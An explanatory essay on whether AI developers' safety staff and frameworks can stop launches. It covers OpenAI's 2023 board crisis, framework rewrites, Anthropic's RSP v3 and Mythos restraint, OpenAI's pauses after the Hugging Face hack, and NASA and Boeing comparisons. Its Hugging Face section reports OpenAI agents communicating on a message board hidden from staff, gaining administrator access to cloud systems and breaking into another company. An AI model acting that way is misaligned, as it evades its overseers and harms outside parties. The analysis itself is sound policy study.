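A developer can devote a large share of its compute to safety and still overrule its safety staff when a launch is due. Whether it overrules them depends on who can stop the company and what happens to those who try. The best evidence comes from a few episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and from two older industries where official investigators determined how safeguards had failed.

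Cases like these can show how a safeguard fails, or that one has held at least once, but not how often either happens. All of them became public, mostly because something had gone wrong. If safety staff quietly talked their managers out of a launch, the public would not hear about it. Outsiders also can't tell whether conscience, lawyers, staff or customers mattered most when a company pauses after an embarrassing accident.

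### OpenAI's directors dismiss Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who quit that day. The board had clear formal authority to dismiss Altman. Investors held no seats, and the directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, not to its shareholders.

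The board's dismissal of Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had removed him.

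Staff held the real authority, but much of it came from Microsoft's offer, which let them leave together and carry on with technology that Microsoft already had the right to use. Without it, they would have had to look for jobs one by one. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI was arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many were loyal to Altman, or angry that the directors wouldn't explain themselves. The letter doesn't show which motive counted most.

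A board needs more than the legal power to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's directors gave no detailed public explanation, and they had no successor whom the staff accepted and no understanding with Microsoft. They could have held out and let the company fall apart, and the employees' letter accused them of saying that this would be consistent with the mission. But most of the researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit overseeing them.

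The OpenAI board crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the directors removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not over product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board's ability to oversee safety was part of the dispute, but no particular launch or safeguard depended on the outcome.

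The staff also had much more power than employees have shown in any dispute over safety. Nobody knows of a case in which nine-tenths of a leading developer's workforce threatened to leave because a model was too dangerous.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks

A company under pressure rarely has to break its safety framework, because it can change the framework first. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework that restrains them, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

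The table shows the main changes since both companies published their first frameworks in late 2023.

| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, October 2024** | Up to six months of improvements between full assessments, instead of three; no fixed safety margin in tests | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more internal criticism and outside advice | Frequent testing had crowded out better testing |
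| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Persuasion no longer a tracked danger; requirements may fall if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | New research on models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards | Other policies cover persuasion; a rival's release may change the overall risk |
| **Anthropic, May 2025** | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was the larger danger |
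| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Commitment to pause now depends on what rivals do | Risk reports every three to six months; published safety goals; outside review in some cases | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |
| **Anthropic, April to July 2026** | At least 200 employees see the full risk report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | The Trust approves outside reviewers and can demand a review; the company must disclose redactions | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |
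| **OpenAI, August 2026** | None | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The Hugging Face hack and the Astra results |

Some of the loosening looks like ordinary learning, since a rushed test every three months may well be worse than a careful one every six. The May 2025 change is harder to judge, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to apply the standard to a model. Its reason may have been sound, but the timing is also consistent with the company being unable to comply.

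Outsiders could more easily tell these explanations apart if companies stated how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks they rated scored below 25% on this. They concluded that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't distinguish honest revision from backsliding when a company doesn't publish a log of changes. Anthropic publishes a log that gives reasons for its changes.

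OpenAI can use its clause about rivals only if it confirms that the danger has really changed, says publicly that it is lowering its requirements, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. It did not rely on the clause when it released Astra. In an older and less visible change, OpenAI had significantly shortened its vetting of new models over several years as competition grew, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

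### Anthropic gives up its unconditional pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 rewrite removed this rule.

Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons. First, its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that it was high either. Second, this ambiguity made it harder to persuade governments to act, and American politics had also turned towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had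 judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It instead admitted that it couldn't keep its promise, which was more honest.

Competition was the other reason. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member defended a more flexible policy over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The mast comparison suits the critics better than the company, because Odysseus had himself tied up in case the Sirens tempted him, and a promise to pause is most useful when a company badly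 wants to continue.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the rewritten policy as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, did not work there when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake and that published aspirations work better. The disagreement depends partly on what the promises were meant to do. If they were meant only to reduce risk from Anthropic's own models, pausing alone might achieve little. But Anthropic had also hoped to influence others, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one.

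A company can also set a bad example. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. If each developer measures its duties against the others', standards can fall at all of them without any company believing it lowered them.

### The new policy meets its first threshold

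Anthropic rewrote the rule before having to follow it at the higher levels. Less than nine months later, on 10 November 2026, it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

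Anthropic had revised the definition of this threshold twice since February. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. The revisions probably weren't an attempt to avoid ever reaching the threshold, since Anthropic then announced that it had reached it, though the July change could have been used that way.

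The announcement still didn't clearly oblige the company to slow down. The policy requires a delay when Anthropic is clearly in the lead, but this hardly applies while American developers are so close together. It also requires a delay if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. METR could not rule out misalignment even at Anthropic, so Anthropic seems unlikely to have strong evidence about every rival. The policy therefore constrains Anthropic least in a close race between developers that can't show their models are safe, which is roughly the present situation.

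Anthropic nevertheless did more than it had to. On 30 November it postponed a training run and paused general releases of new advanced models, Scripps News reported. It has also kept several promises it added in February. It publishes the risk reports, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished one goal nearly three months early. That goal was to automate the search for ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, with results at least as good as those of all the outsiders it pays to do the same work.

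Promises to publish a report or build a better test are easier to keep than a promise to stop, because keeping them costs money but doesn't hand customers to a rival. Investors may make stopping even harder. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), The Information reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings even before the company listed its shares, though another investor called the warnings credible. After the listing, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried that public shareholders would push the company to protect its lead, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*.

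### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks on them without human help. Some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of technology companies and maintainers of important software so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

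Leadership had both formal and real authority here, and Anthropic's policy did not require it to hold the model back. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in sensitive settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic's best-known act of restraint therefore came from its leaders' judgment, six weeks after they had loosened the formal rules.

This supports the view that good leaders can do more than their rules require. It also shows how much depends on who the leaders are, because a different chief executive could have released the model without breaching the policy.

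It is unclear how much the restriction cost Anthropic. The company offered its partners up to $100 million in free use and gave up general sales for about two months, until it released a version with stronger safeguards in June. One of its product managers described that release too as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But Anthropic could charge its partners once the free use ran out, and the restriction advertised the model's power. Anthropic held a record share listing in November, so the restraint can't have done its business much lasting harm.

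The danger was also unusually easy to act on because Anthropic could demonstrate the flaws, the likely victims included its own customers, and an attack might have followed within days of release. Leaders would find it harder to hold back a profitable model over a small chance that it was hiding its aims.

### OpenAI stops training after the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 came after its internal safeguards failed. The company had seen warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its agents had left one another notes for months on a message board that staff didn't know about, Forlini reported, and they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Reuters found that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and at high speed,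 and that employees struggled to keep up with the data. Nobody has shown that competition caused this, but a company in less of a hurry could have run fewer evaluations at a time and kept up with the data.

Immediately after the hack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could safely restart, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work into more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said teams whose work didn't meet the new requirements would have to wait "as long as it takes", Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported.

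It is uncertain who ordered the pause. OpenAI named no person or committee in its announcement, and it didn't answer when Reuters asked on what date the two weeks began. According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. That commitment can't explain the first stoppage, which came before OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the hack, with outside advisers and evaluators taking part, according to OpenAI (2026), but this doesn't show that the committee ordered the pause. Leadership most likely ordered it, partly because of the framework and partly because of the hack.

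The cost is also uncertain. Experts told Forlini that investigating the hack probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The delays and engineering work must have cost far more.

OpenAI paused while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. So at least one developer has slowed down without a guarantee that its competitors would. However, a company that hadn't had a public accident would lack some of OpenAI's reasons to pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed if OpenAI hadn't paused. The threat of departures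 may have helped to stop the training run, as it had helped to restore OpenAI's chief executive in 2023.

The pause was also short. In late September OpenAI halted training of its newest models again after finding more cases of agents acting in unauthorised ways, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. The company said it might need to "hit pause" again. A second pause in three months could mean that the first repairs were inadequate, or that better monitoring was catching problems the company used to miss.

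The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, the month of the hack, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### NASA separates safety from the schedule

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

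The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report that August, blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Managers of the shuttle programme controlled the budget, the schedule and the technical requirements, and could waive a requirement to let a shuttle fly. The safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding. NASA was also working towards a Space Station launch on 19 February 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers worried about Columbia had to prove it was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

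The programme managers had both formal and real authority, while the engineers had the relevant knowledge but no way to make anyone act on it.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority to own the requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA tried this and then spread the authority among its engineering, safety and medical staff. Under the resulting rules, a programme manager who wants to go ahead despite a remaining danger needs the formal agreement of these technical authorities. If they and the manager disagree, the dispute goes up separate chains of command, if necessary to NASA's administrator. When human life is at risk, the people taking the risk must also consent.

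A dispute in June 2006 tested the separation. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. Discovery flew safely, but that doesn't prove he was right. The reform had ensured that the administrator heard the objection from people whose budgets the programme couldn't cut, but it left the final decision with him.

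A developer could fund its safety team from a budget that product managers don't control, and require the team's signature before anyone waives a test or launches with a known fault. This would give the team more power than auditors have under the three lines model of risk management, where auditors can report a problem to the board but can't refuse permission.

But NASA had advantages that an AI developer lacks. It grounded the shuttles for nearly two and a half years after Columbia without losing customers to a competitor. Its engineers also had detailed requirements to enforce. AI has few agreed technical standards, so a safety team would often have to argue about what the requirement should be before it could refuse to waive it. Astronauts can also consent to a dangerous flight, but a developer has no way to get consent from everyone a dangerous model might harm.

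### Boeing's employees check the 737 MAX for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had formal authority over whether the Boeing 737 MAX could fly. For decades, though, it had delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, partly because the agency couldn't match their expertise or the size of their workforce. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA while the company paid them. By late 2016, the agency had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

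Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model. Its own plane had software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Faulty readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes how safety information did not reach the regulator. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the result, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing later gave the software much more power to move the nose, and key FAA officials didn't know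 about that change either.

The company also had a financial reason to present the system as minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the new model in a simulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing therefore had much of the real authority, since the FAA could hardly object to a danger it didn't know about. More government experts might not have been enough, because FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions, the committee found. In December 2020 Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, assign its own advisers to them, and penalise supervisors who interfere with their work.

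The comparison with AI is loose because the FAA had approval power to delegate. No American regulator has to approve a frontier model before release, so a developer's safety staff owe no similar duty to the government, and the developer signs off on its own work. Aviation also has detailed standards, and crashes leave wreckage and flight recorders. Two similar accidents within five months led regulators to one piece of software. They grounded the plane worldwide, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. If a misaligned model caused harm, investigators might struggle to find the fault, and operators might be unable to recall every copy.

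The case would become more relevant if Congress passed Senator Schiff's bill requiring approval before each release. The federal testing centre is short of staff, as the FAA was, and would have reason to let developers' employees do much of the checking. Those employees would know the models best, but their pay, and often the value of their shares, would depend on the company whose launch they could delay.
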